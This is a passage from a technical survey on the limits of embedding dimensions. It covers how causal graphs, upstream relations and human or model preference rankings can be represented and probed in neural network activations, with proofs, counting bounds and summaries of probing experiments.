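Why real embedding models fail on LIMIT is less clear. S and colleagues attribute the failure to a shift in domain and a mismatch between the models' measure of similarity and the task's definition of relevance. They report that fine-tuning can improve recall substantially, whereas Weller and colleagues found almost no benefit from training on similar queries. Both groups found that models with several vectors per text do much better. In a later version of their paper, Wang and colleagues show that simple single-vector baselines can fit LIMIT and beat the published scores of the large embedding models, but only by overfitting.

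Extra dimensions can help in practice even when fewer would be enough in principle. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) derives formulas that accurately predict a search model's performance from its size and embedding dimension. Scores on LIMIT also kept rising with the number of dimensions, far beyond the 12 that the small version needs. Extra dimensions may make it easier to find good vectors by training. They similarly helped the random construction on WordNet, where recall rose from 14.4% at 64 dimensions to 100% at 1,024, although an exact solution exists in 152.

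## Which causal graphs can be represented, and at what cost?

A causal graph is a directed acyclic graph (DAG) whose nodes are variables, with an edge from each variable to every variable it affects directly. Suppose a network has one activation for each variable. We might want to read from these activations how closely two variables are connected, whether one is upstream of the other, or whether an edge joins them. A graph can be easy to represent for one of these relations and hard for another.

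Suppose rain makes roads wet, and wet roads cause accidents. Rain may also cause accidents directly, by reducing visibility. With or without a direct edge from rain to accidents, rain is upstream of wet roads and accidents, and wet roads are upstream of accidents. So we can't tell from the upstream relations whether the direct edge exists. But we need to know this to predict the effect of an intervention. If better drainage keeps roads dry, rain will still cause accidents only when the direct edge exists. In a chain of ten variables, 36 pairs are not neighbours, and each of them may or may not have a direct edge, so about 69 billion (2^36) causal graphs share the same upstream relations.

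Graph distance, which ignores the direction of edges, supplies the missing information. Two variables share an edge exactly when their distance is 1, and the upstream relation then gives the edge's direction. A distance readout with distortion below 2 is accurate enough, because it places every pair that shares an edge closer together than any pair that doesn't, so a threshold can separate them.

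### How closely are two variables connected?

Suppose a cause affects an effect only through m mediators, as when a drug lowers mortality by changing blood pressure, cholesterol and weight. Each mediator is at distance 1 from both the cause and the effect. The cause and effect are at distance 2 from each other, and so are any two mediators.

To apply Schoenberg's criterion for exact squared-distance embeddings, give the cause and the effect a weight of m each and every mediator a weight of −2, so that the weights sum to zero. The pair of cause and effect contributes 4m² to the sum, the pairs of mediators contribute 8m(m − 1), and the edges contribute −8m². The total is

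4m² + 8m(m − 1) − 8m² = 4m(m − 2).

This is positive for three or more mediators, so no exact embedding exists. The ratio of the positive part to the negative part gives a lower bound on the distortion of squared distances:

(12m² − 8m) / 8m² = 3/2 − 1/m.

A simple placement attains this bound. The mediators are at the corners of a regular simplex (a triangle for m = 3, a tetrahedron for m = 4), and the cause and effect are on opposite sides of its centre, on a line perpendicular to the simplex. For three mediators, the triangle's corners are √(4/7) from its centre, and the cause and effect are √(3/7) from it. Every edge of the graph then has a squared length of 4/7 + 3/7 = 1. The squared distance between cause and effect is 4 · 3/7 = 12/7, and between two mediators it is 3 · 4/7 = 12/7. Both should be 2, so the distortion is 2/(12/7) = 7/6.

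A direct edge from cause to effect makes the graph easier to embed, because the two no longer have to be far apart. The table gives the smallest possible distortion in each case.

| Number of mediators | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 1 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Squared distance, with a direct edge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| Plain distance | 1.41 | 1.53 | 1.58 | 1.67 | 1.73 |

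All of these values are below 2, so a threshold on distance still finds every edge.

Mediation can also repeat at smaller scales. We can replace one edge with two mediated paths of two edges each, do the same to each of the four new edges, and continue for k rounds. Each replacement creates a loop of four edges, whose squared diagonals add up to no more than its squared sides in any Euclidean placement. When we add these inequalities for all the loops, the intermediate edges cancel. The squared lengths of the final edges must then add up to at least the squared distance from the original cause to the original effect plus the squared distances between paired mediators. In the graph, the squared lengths of the final edges add up to only 4^k, while the other total is (k + 1)4^k, with 4^k from the original cause and effect and another 4^k from the mediators in each round. Plain distance therefore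 has a distortion of at least √(k + 1). After ten rounds, the graph has about 700,000 variables and the bound is 3.3.

With squared distance, the distortion of these graphs stays below a constant, however many rounds there are. The graphs are series-parallel, which means we can build them from single edges by repeatedly joining two graphs end to end or side by side. ℓ1 distance can match the distances in any series-parallel graph to within a constant factor, and squared Euclidean distance can match any ℓ1 distance exactly.

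Causal graphs in general have no such guarantee. Any graph becomes a DAG if we number its nodes and point each edge towards the higher-numbered node. An expander with three neighbours per node can therefore become a causal graph in which no variable has more than three direct causes, yet its distortion is of order log n for both plain and squared distance.

### Which variables are upstream?

The mediator graph is easy for a dot-product readout of upstream relations, whatever the number of mediators. Give the cause level 0, the mediators level 1 and the effect level 2, and let

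a_u = (−level of u − ½, 1) and b_v = (1, level of v).

The score is then v's level minus u's level, minus ½, which is positive exactly when u is upstream of v.

Some causal graphs, however, need a number of dimensions proportional to their number of variables. Gokhale and colleagues prove this by counting. They split n variables into n/2 causes and n/2 effects, and allow edges only from causes to effects. Each of the n²/4 possible edges can be present or absent, and each combination of edges gives a different upstream relation, so there are 2^(n²/4) relations to represent.

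When d is small, a readout in d dimensions has too few sign patterns (combinations of positive and negative scores) to represent all 2^(n²/4) graphs. The vectors for the causes and effects contain dn numbers in total, and each score is a polynomial of degree 2 in these numbers. By Warren's theorem, these polynomials have at most (2en/d)^(dn) sign patterns, where e is about 2.718. This bound reaches 2^(n²/4) only if d is at least about 0.034n.

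With 4,096 dimensions, the bound therefore rules out some causal graphs with 120,000 variables. It is no obstacle for the graphs that people usually draw, because n dimensions are always enough for n variables. (The score matrix has n rows, so its rank is at most n.)

The bound also applies to direct edges, since every upstream relation in these two-layer graphs is a direct edge. In other graphs, the two relations can require very different numbers of dimensions. A chain of n variables with arbitrary shortcuts needs only two dimensions for upstream relations, because comparing two variables' positions in the chain is enough to tell which is upstream. But its direct edges can form almost any pattern between the first half of the chain and the second, so they can require a number of dimensions proportional to n.

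When each variable has at most two direct effects, the upstream relation can require many more dimensions than the direct edges. The polynomial construction for picking out k documents recovers the direct edges in five dimensions. But branching paths of intermediate variables can connect t causes to t effects in any pattern, using on the order of t² variables in total. For some patterns, the upstream relation then requires on the order of t dimensions, which is on the order of the square root of the number of variables.

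### Graphs that need fewer dimensions

The worst case has edges in every possible combination. Gokhale and colleagues show that graphs closer to trees, as measured by treewidth, need far fewer dimensions. To find the treewidth, we ignore the direction of the edges, cover the nodes with overlapping groups and arrange these groups in a tree. The two ends of every edge must share a group, and the groups containing any given node must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest group minus 1, in the arrangement that makes the largest group as small as possible. A tree has treewidth 1, because its groups can be the pairs of nodes joined by an edge. The mediator graph has treewidth 2 when there are two or more mediators, because each group can contain the cause, the effect and one mediator.

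A graph with n nodes and treewidth t has a dot-product readout of upstream relations in O(t log n) dimensions. Removing at most t + 1 nodes can split any such graph into two sets with no edges between them, each containing at most two thirds of the nodes. The construction represents both sets in the same coordinates and adds two coordinates that give a large negative score to any pair from different sets. It also adds one coordinate for each removed node s. This coordinate is large in a_u when u can reach s, and large in b_v when s can reach v, so any pair connected by a path through s gets a large positive score. The same construction is applied recursively within each set.

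Each round adds at most t + 3 coordinates, where t is the graph's treewidth, and there are at most about log n / log 1.5 rounds. WordNet has a treewidth of at most 37, so the construction needs at most about 1,100 dimensions to represent it, and in practice used only 152. The construction also works for graphs with feedback loops. A counting argument shows that some graphs with treewidth t need on the order of t/log(n/t) dimensions.

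Another measure counts the DAG's cross-edges relative to a forest within it, in which every node has at most one parent. An edge from x to y is a cross-edge if the forest contains no path from x to y. With k cross-edges, 3 + k dimensions are enough, because three are enough for the forest, as for any tree, and each cross-edge adds one. The dimension for a cross-edge adds a large positive score to the pair (u, v) whenever u can reach x and y can reach v. The small taxonomy with "aquatic organism" as a second parent of fish has one cross-edge, so four dimensions are enough.

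Neither treewidth nor the number of cross-edges is always the better measure. If n variables have a fixed order and each affects all later ones, the treewidth is n − 1, but there are no cross-edges because a single chain passes through all the variables. If the variables come in layers of two, and each affects both variables in the next layer, the treewidth is at most 3, but the number of cross-edges grows with the number of layers.

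How much can cross-edges cost? Gokhale and colleagues prove that some graphs with k cross-edges need at least on the order of k^(1/4) dimensions, using Hadamard matrices. These are square matrices with entries of 1 and −1 whose rows are all perpendicular to each other, such as

| | Effect 1 | Effect 2 | Effect 3 | Effect 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cause 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
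| Cause 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Cause 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Let cause i affect effect j when entry (i, j) is 1. In a t × t matrix of the kind they use, cause 1 affects every effect, and each other cause affects half of them. If the forest consists of the edges from cause 1, the remaining t(t − 1)/2 edges are cross-edges.

The lower bound comes from Forster's theorem that the sign rank of a t × t sign matrix M is at least t/‖M‖, where ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. In outline, suppose that unit vectors a_i and b_j in d dimensions give scores a_i·b_j whose signs match the entries of M. Forster showed that we can adjust the vectors, without changing any signs, so that the a_i spread evenly in all directions. The squared scores for each b_j then add up to t/d. Since no score exceeds 1 in size, the sizes of the scores for each b_j add up to at least t/d, and the total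 over all t of the b_j is at least t²/d. Because the signs match, this total equals the sum of M_ij (a_i·b_j), which is at most t‖M‖. Hence d ≥ t/‖M‖.

A Hadamard matrix stretches every vector by a factor of exactly √t, so the graph needs at least √t dimensions. For t = 1,024, the graph has 523,776 cross-edges and needs at least 32 dimensions. The upper bound of 3 + k is useless for this graph, since 2,048 dimensions are enough for its 2,048 variables.

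### Separating order from distance

An embedding can also store upstream relations and distances in separate coordinates. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, Kratsios and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Spacetimes for DAG Representation Learning*, train a network that gives each variable several time coordinates and several space coordinates. A variable u counts as upstream of v when each of u's time coordinates is less than or equal to the corresponding coordinate of v. The distance between them depends only on the space coordinates.

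One time coordinate cannot represent two mediators when neither is upstream of the other, because any two numbers are in some order. With two coordinates, we can represent three such mediators by putting the cause at (0, 0), the mediators at (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), and the effect at (4, 4). Of any two mediators, each is ahead in one coordinate and behind in the other, so neither is upstream of the other.

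Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues prove that the number of time coordinates never has to exceed the graph's width, which is the largest number of variables of which none is upstream of another. With as many space coordinates as variables, the distances can be exact too. With fewer, the guarantee depends on the number K of balls of half the radius that it takes to cover any ball in the graph: on the order of log K space coordinates give a distortion of order log⁵ K. (The paper's abstract gives a different rate, 1 + O(log k) for k variables.)

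They also state that two time coordinates are enough if and only if the graph's Hasse diagram is planar. A Hasse diagram leaves out every edge that a longer path already implies, and a graph is planar if we can draw it without crossing edges. This rule fails in both directions. For example, if three causes each affect the same three effects, the diagram is not planar, but two coordinates are enough. The causes can go at (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), and the effects at (4, 6), (5, 5) and (6, 4).

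Now suppose instead that each of the three causes affects every effect except the one with its own number. The diagram is a loop of six edges, which is planar. Since cause i is not upstream of effect i, some time coordinate must be greater for cause i than for effect i. With only two coordinates, the same one must do this for two of the numbers, say 1 and 2. In that coordinate,

cause 1 > effect 1 ≥ cause 2 > effect 2 ≥ cause 1,

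which is impossible. By the same argument, n causes and n effects with this pattern need n time coordinates. A dot-product readout needs only three dimensions for any n, because cause i and effect i can share a position on a circle, where a threshold separates them from all other pairs.

The readout of a neural spacetime is not linear. Upstream relations depend on several comparisons that must all hold after a learned network has transformed the time coordinates. The distance function raises differences between coordinates to learned powers and mixes them over several layers. So even a perfect neural spacetime would not show that a linear probe could recover the graph from the network's original input.

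In tests on three gene regulatory networks, the fraction of edges that the method gave the right direction rounded to 1.00. The average distortion was between 1.00 and 1.06, and the largest distortion fell from 10–19 with two space and two time coordinates to 1.2–1.6 with ten of each. However, the direction score counts only pairs of variables that share an edge, so a single time coordinate that lists all the variables in causal order would also get a perfect score, even though it would make every variable upstream of all later ones. Training also used only these pairs, so the results give little evidence about whether the method represents unrelated variables as unrelated.

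### Causal graphs in a network's activations

The closest experiment to reading a causal graph from a language model's activations uses a small transformer and an invented language. In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) generated text from four-variable causal models in which each variable is a constant plus a weighted sum of earlier variables and some noise. The six edge weights and four constants can each be −1, 0 or 1, and the text covered all 3^10 = 59,049 resulting models.

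Each line of text starts with a label for its type, followed by a four-letter code for one of these models. Some lines then list values of the variables after an intervention. Others contain a question about what the values would have been under a different intervention, followed by the answer. For 1,000 of the models, the training text included only lines of the first kind, but the transformer answered questions about these models with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.24 for always guessing the average. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that it combined causal structures it had discovered with a general method of inference.

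They then trained linear probes to read each weight from the activation at the last letter of the code, and tested the probes on 1,000 held-out models. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Edge | 1→2 | 1→3 | 1→4 | 2→3 | 2→4 | 3→4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the best layer | 76% | 67% | 65% | 77% | 66% | 69% |

The probes thus find information about every edge, but they would rarely recover a whole graph. If their errors were independent, they would get all six weights right for only about 12% of the models.

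Butkus and Kriegeskorte tested whether the transformer uses this information by changing its activations at layer 3 until the probe's output for the weight of edge 1→2 was 1 instead of 0. In the example they show, the transformer's answers changed to match the altered causal model. This is good evidence that the transformer used the information in that case, although the layer 3 probe for this edge was right only 40% of the time.

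In this experiment, one activation represents the whole graph, so the bounds for readouts with one activation per variable do not apply, but another limit does. If n variables have a fixed order, there are E = n(n − 1)/2 possible edges. A direction readout for each edge divides activation space with a hyperplane, and representing every graph requires an activation for each of the 2^E combinations of sides. E hyperplanes in fewer than E dimensions cannot produce all of these combinations. For instance, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three edges require eight. A space with 4,096 dimensions can therefore represent every causal graph on 91 variables in this way, but not on 92. The transformer in the experiment had 512 dimensions for ten weights, so a lack of dimensions does not explain the probes' errors.

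No comparable experiment seems to have recovered a causal graph of several variables from the activations of a general-purpose language model. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, tested one cause and one effect at a time, using 80 questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. In each of eight models, a linear probe trained only on questions that agree with common sense recovered the answer supported by the premises at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. Removing the corresponding direction from one model's activations nearly eliminated the difference between its responses to opposite versions of a question, but moving activations along that direction did not reliably change its answers. A probe for the answer to one causal question recovers a single label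 from one direction, which does not show that the model represents a graph.

Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, recovered graphs with one vector per node, but these were graphs of proofs. Each node is a statement, and edges run from the premises of a step to its conclusion. They gave the model a puzzle's facts and rules together with one statement, and averaged the activations over that statement's tokens to get its vector. One probe predicted the statement's depth in the proof. Two others used weighted sums of the absolute coordinate differences between two statements' vectors, one to predict how far apart the statements were in the graph and the other to predict whether they shared an edge. The researchers then directed each edge from the shallower statement to the deeper one.

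In Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, the probes worked best around layer 25. They did much worse when the model was given a statement without the rest of the puzzle, and failed almost completely when trained on shuffled labels. But most of a proof's edges can be predicted from depth alone. Among pairs of statements up to five levels apart, 82% of the edges connect adjacent levels, and 90% of the pairs on adjacent levels share an edge. Recovering these graphs is therefore only weak evidence that the model distinguishes direct edges from longer connections.

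Zhong and colleagues also changed the activations of the smaller Qwen3-4B to bring the probes' predictions closer to the correct proof. On puzzles the model had originally got wrong, the number of correct answers in 363 attempts rose from 47 to 63 after one change and to 73 after three. Since they calculated these changes from the correct proof, the changes may have given the model information about the answer.

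Other studies extract causal graphs from different parts of a network's computation. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, for example, uses the attention matrices of a transformer trained on Othello and chess, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* uses the sensitivity of a model's predictions to past inputs. Jin and Rinard (2024) do probe activations in *Latent Causal Probing*, but for the values of hidden variables in a causal model, not its edges.

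### The causal inner product

The "causal inner product" of Park and colleagues has little to do with causal graphs. It is a way of measuring angles between concept vectors that makes two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as the gender of a word and its language. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) calculates it as

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Σ⁻¹ y,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the model's output word vectors. The word "causal" refers to interventions on the model's output.

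This inner product is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two variables is the cause. Two variables' directions can also be at right angles even when one variable affects the other. For example, smoking causes lung cancer, but a text can describe a smoker or a non-smoker, with or without lung cancer, so the two concepts can vary independently in what a model writes.

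## Which preference orderings can be represented?

A ranking is much easier to represent than a causal graph because it needs only one direction. If the items lie along a line in order of preference, projecting onto that line recovers the ranking. For example, a reward model, which is a language model trained on people's choices between pairs of replies, typically scores a reply by projecting its activation onto one learned vector w. If the replies' activations are affinely independent, we can choose w to produce any ranking of the replies.

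But people disagree, so a network may have to represent many rankings of the same n items. Suppose the items' activations stay fixed and each person has a different vector w. How many of the n! possible rankings can different choices of w produce?

### Counting rankings

In the plane, the ranking changes as w turns through a full circle. Two items swap places when w is perpendicular to the line through them, which happens twice per turn. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so at most n(n − 1) rankings appear. For ten items, this is at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings.

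Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, found the number Q(n, d) for any dimension, assuming that no three items lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. It follows from

Q(n + 1, d) = Q(n, d) + n · Q(n, d − 1),

with Q(2, d) = 2 and Q(n, 1) = 2. To see why, consider the space of all vectors w. For each pair of items, the vectors that give both the same score form a hyperplane, and these hyperplanes cut the space into regions, one for each ranking. A new item adds n hyperplanes, one for each tie with an old item. The old hyperplanes cut each new one into Q(n, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. Two new hyperplanes never cross inside a region, because a vector that ties the new item with two old ones also ties the old ones with each other.

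Ten items can be ranked in 1,742 ways in three dimensions and 18,990 ways in four. Every ranking is possible when d is at least n − 1, but the share of rankings that are possible falls quickly as d drops below that. A space with 4,096 dimensions allows every ranking of 4,097 items, just under half of the rankings of 4,105 items, and fewer than one in a billion of the rankings of 4,130 items. These figures come from a formula in Cover's paper. The share equals the probability of getting at least n − 1 − d heads in n − 2 coin tosses, where the chances of heads are 1/3, 1/4 and so on down to 1/n. About 4,100 such tosses produce only seven heads on average, so the share is tiny when many more heads are needed.

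The positions of the items affect which rankings are possible, but not how many. Four points in the plane allow 12 of the 24 rankings. If the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, each can be ranked first. If one lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, as a compromise between three options would, no direction ranks it first or last. A direction readout therefore cannot represent a person who likes the compromise best.

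### Ideal points

A compromise can be a favourite in the ideal-point model, which is common in political science. Each person has a point p, and prefers items that are nearer to p. The squared distance from p to an item x is

‖x‖² − 2p·x + ‖p‖²,

and the last term is the same for every item. Ranking by distance is therefore the same as ranking by a direction after giving each item one extra coordinate, ‖x‖². Good and Tideman counted these rankings in 1977, and Zaslavsky gives a new proof of their formula in *Perpendicular dissections of space* (2010). In *D-dimensional orderings and Stirling numbers* (Smith, 2014), Smith shows that the count obeys Cover's recurrence, but starts from a larger number of rankings on a line. For ten items, the numbers of possible rankings are as follows.

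| Dimensions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direction for each person | 2 | 90 | 1,742 | 18,990 | 128,288 | 2,903,040 | 3,628,800 |
| An ideal point for each person | 46 | 916 | 10,366 | 73,639 | 342,964 | 3,265,920 | 3,628,800 |

If we can also choose where to put the items, the rankings of I people over A items always fit in min(I, A − 1) dimensions, as Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2004) proved in *Euclidean preferences*. They also proved that fewer dimensions are not always enough if rankings can include ties.

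To fit rankings of A items in A − 1 dimensions, we can put the items at the corners of a regular simplex, where every ranking by distance is possible. To fit the rankings of I people in I dimensions, we can use each item's negated ranks as its coordinates and put each person far out on the positive side of their own axis, so that differences along that axis dominate the distances. *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms* (Zeitlin and Coupette, 2025) illustrates the second method with two people and five items. One person ranks the items 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the other ranks them 2, 4, 5, 1, 3. Item 1 is first for one person and fourth for the other, so it goes at (−1, −4). With the first person at (10, 0), the squared distances to items 1 to 5 are 137, 145, 194, 200 and 234, which matches that person's ranking.

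Fewer dimensions can fail even without ties. Take three people with these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | C | A | B |

These rankings do not fit on a line, because the middle item on a line is never the farthest from anyone, but each of the three items here comes last for somebody. They do fit in the plane, where *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences* (Bulteau and Chen, 2022) places A at (0, 2), B at (2, −1) and C at (−2, −1), with the three people at (2, 2), (1, −1) and (−2, 0).

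The same circular pattern with k people and k items needs k − 1 dimensions. In fewer dimensions, the items x_j are affinely dependent, so some weights c_j, not all zero, satisfy Σ c_j = 0 and Σ c_j x_j = 0. Expanding the squares shows that Σ c_j ‖x_j − p‖² is the same number K for every point p. We add up the weights while going round the circle of items. If we start just after the running total reaches its lowest value, the new total never falls below zero. For the person whose ranking starts there, the positive weights therefore tend to fall on nearer items, which makes K negative. Starting just after the highest value gives a person for whom K is positive, which contradicts K being the same for every point.

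Without ties, the worst case therefore needs at least min(I, A) − 1 dimensions, at most one less than the general limit. Bulteau and Chen searched 12.7 million cases by computer and found that two dimensions are enough for three people ranking up to seven items. With eight items, some rankings need a third dimension.

These limits do not depend much on how we measure distance. In 2026, Zeitlin and Coupette published a proof that min(I, A − 1) dimensions are enough under every p-norm. A p-norm replaces the squares in the Euclidean formula with p-th powers. The construction from ranks works for every p above 1, but people may have to be placed exponentially farther away as p approaches 1. An earlier proof covers p = 1 with a different construction. Any two rankings fit in the plane under any norm, and Zeitlin and Coupette conjecture that the general limit also holds for every norm.

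### Random rankings and real opinions

*Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre, 2023) shows that almost all lists of rankings can fail to fit when people rank items at random and the dimension is small. The proof bounds the probability that a circular pattern occurs. Suppose 100 people rank eight items at random, and the items are split into two groups of four. For each group, there is a 94% chance that all four rankings of a given circular pattern appear. One such pattern is enough to rule out the plane, so at least 99.6% of these lists do not fit in it.

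Thorburn and colleagues also bound the error for a new person with a random ranking. In some cases, even the closest ranking that the model can represent puts at least 7% of pairs in the wrong order. Their proof assumes that the existing list contains at least as many different rankings as the space can represent at once. Their formula overestimates this number, giving 13,122 for ten items in the plane when the exact number is 916.

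The exact number gives a stronger bound without the assumption. Only 1,717 rankings of ten items can be reached from a given ranking by swapping neighbouring items at most five times. So at most 1.6 million of the 3.6 million possible rankings are within five swaps of one of the 916 available rankings. Repeating this calculation for other numbers of swaps shows that a random ranking is on average at least 5.3 swaps from the nearest available one, which means the model orders at least about 12% of the 45 pairs incorrectly on average.

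Real opinions have structure, and a small number of dimensions can capture much of it. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested this in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, using 11 datasets from online deliberations, where people write statements and rate or vote on others. A text embedding model should place a person's own statement closer to statements they like than to ones they dislike. Standard models often fail to do this because they respond to wording. For example, one model places "It should be legal. Religion has no place in politics" closer to a version with the opposite meaning than to a paraphrase.

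To measure this, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o write 875 "hard triplets", each with a real statement, a similarly worded version with the opposite opinion, and a differently worded version with the same opinion. A widely used model, all-mpnet-base-v2, ordered 57.8% of real comparisons correctly but only 8.2% of the hard triplets. They then tried two remedies on a stronger model, sentence-T5-XL. One was to fine-tune it on separate synthetic hard triplets, and the other was to keep it unchanged and learn a linear map to 20 dimensions from people's votes on each topic.

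| Readout | Real comparisons | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, original model | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| Cosine similarity, fine-tuned model | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| Distance after the linear map | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Dot product after the linear map | 77.9% | 73.3% |

The third row is an ideal-point model, in which a person's ideal point is the image of their own statement under the linear map. Accuracy stopped rising at about 20 dimensions, so the remaining errors are probably not due to a lack of dimensions. Replacing the linear map with a nonlinear network lowered accuracy on both tests, to 73.5% and 66.5%. The original embeddings therefore contained preference information in linear form, although cosine similarity mixed it with information about wording.

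### Triplets and nearest neighbours

Many datasets contain only triplets of the form "i is closer to j than to k", not full rankings. *Embedding Dimension of Contrastive Learning and k-Nearest Neighbors* (Avdiukhin, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2024) proves that any m triplets that don't contradict each other can be represented in a Euclidean space with on the order of √m dimensions, and that some sets need this many.

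The construction gives all items vectors of the same length, so only inner products affect the comparisons. It places the items one by one, in an order that ensures each new item appears in triplets with fewer than 2√m earlier ones. The inner products required with those earlier items give a system of linear equations, which has a solution in 2√m dimensions. Another 2√m dimensions make the lengths equal without affecting the comparisons. The total is 4√m, so a million triplets can be represented in 4,000 dimensions.

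The same method preserves the order of each item's k nearest neighbours in 4(k + 1) dimensions, or 44 for ten neighbours, regardless of the number of items, n. However, other items may end up closer than these neighbours. Preventing this takes more dimensions, but the number of dimensions grows only as a power of k and of log n.

If the space is too small, an embedding may do little better than guessing. Placing all items at random on a line satisfies half of the triplets on average. In *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch*, Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo (2026) prove that for every D of at least 240, some sets of triplets fit perfectly in D dimensions, but no embedding in a certain fraction of D dimensions satisfies much more than half of them. The proof uses random triplets, and an embedding with too few coordinates per item has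 too few free parameters to fit them. The loss is smaller on real data. In tests the paper cites, randomly removing up to half of a text encoder's dimensions lowered its performance by less than 10%.

### Cycles

In the circular example with three people, each person has a consistent ranking, but the group does not. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scalar score can represent this cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Adding dimensions to the activations does not help as long as the readout gives each item one score.

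A readout that takes two items at once can represent the cycle in the plane. Put A, B and C at (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart, and let the score for preferring u to v be

u₁v₂ − u₂v₁.

For vectors of length 1, the score u₁v₂ − u₂v₁ is the sine of the angle from u to v. It equals √3/2 for (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A), and −√3/2 for the reverse pairs. The score is a dot-product readout because it is the inner product of v with (−u₂, u₁). It can also represent an ordinary ranking. If each item is at (r, 1), where r is its reward, the score is the first item's reward minus the second's.

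Reward models usually have no such second dimension. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that the log-odds of preferring one reply to another equal the difference between their rewards. Around a cycle, these differences must sum to zero. In the example, each preference has odds of 2 to 1, so the log-odds sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, rather than zero. The best fit gives all three replies the same reward and predicts that people choose at random, although each person has a definite ranking.

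*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same numbers to study how the embedding affects reward models. The paper splits a reward model's avoidable error into one part that arises when the embedding maps different replies to the same point, and another that arises when the remaining preferences do not fit any scalar reward. A richer embedding reduces the first part but can increase the second by exposing more cycles.

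In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot replies, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate embedding dimension. But a richer embedding cannot make the best possible fit worse, because a sufficiently flexible reward model can ignore the extra detail. The increase in error at higher dimensions must therefore come from how the models were fitted or from restrictions on their rewards.

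How common are cycles? If three people rank three replies at random, majority preferences form a cycle in 5.6% of cases. With very many people, the figure is about 8.8%. A hundred replies contain 33 separate groups of three, so with very many people the chance of at least one cycle is over 95%. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Liu and colleagues that this chance approaches 1 exponentially fast. (They attribute this to the growing number of annotators, but with only three randomly ranked replies, the chance would level off at 8.8%.)

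Real preferences are more alike than random ones, and no study seems to have measured how often cycles occur in the human feedback used to train language models. The error that Dong and colleagues measured doesn't show this, because it can be positive without a cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with odds of 2 to 1. These preferences form a consistent ranking, but the Bradley–Terry model would require odds of 4 to 1 for A over C.

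### Probes for preferences

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether a linear probe can read a language model's own preferences. Using the "utility engineering" method that Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, they repeatedly gave a model two tasks and let it choose which one to complete, then fitted a single number, or utility, to each task to explain the choices. They trained a linear probe on 4,000 tasks to predict these utilities from the activation at the end of each task's prompt, and tested it on 1,000 others.

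| Correlation between predicted and fitted utilities | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Tasks on topics left out of training | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Probes on a separate text encoder did worse, so the content of the tasks does not fully explain these results. The probe's vector also affects Gemma's choices. Adding it to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other made the model choose the first task about 99% of the time, compared with 1% when the signs were reversed. A random vector had no effect.

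The method cannot show whether the model's preferences contain cycles, because it fits one utility per task before training the probe. High correlations show only that the probe can predict the consistent part of the model's choices.

Gilg and colleagues also tested the probe on different personas, which rank the same tasks differently. When they prompted Gemma to be evil, its utilities correlated at −0.15 with the default assistant's. The probe trained on the assistant still predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.24. This correlation is weak, but we would expect a negative one if the probe only recovered the assistant's preferences. In another test, the probe scored harmful conversations 4.52 points below harmless ones for the assistant, but 1.15 points above them for the evil persona.

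One vector can produce any number of rankings in this way, because the prompt changes the tasks' activations while the direction stays fixed. Cover's count therefore does not limit how many personas a model can represent like this, since it applies to fixed items ranked along different directions.

Human preferences appear to be harder to read from a model's activations. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), a linear probe identified the reply that people preferred in about 61% of new pairs, down from the 84.5% reported in the paper's first version. The figure for a nonlinear readout fell from 95.2% to about 65%. Kirin warns that tests on pairs can make a readout look better than it is.

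Kirin also examined whether the model compares the two replies or evaluates each separately. A linear probe cannot answer this, because even when it receives both activations, its output is the sum of one score for each reply. It therefore cannot represent a cycle of preferences. A readout that multiplies coordinates of the two activations, such as u₁v₂ − u₂v₁, can represent one. In Kirin's tests, a readout that took both replies together had a small estimated advantage over one that scored them separately, but the result was inconclusive.

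## Do language models store syntax trees and taxonomies in these forms?

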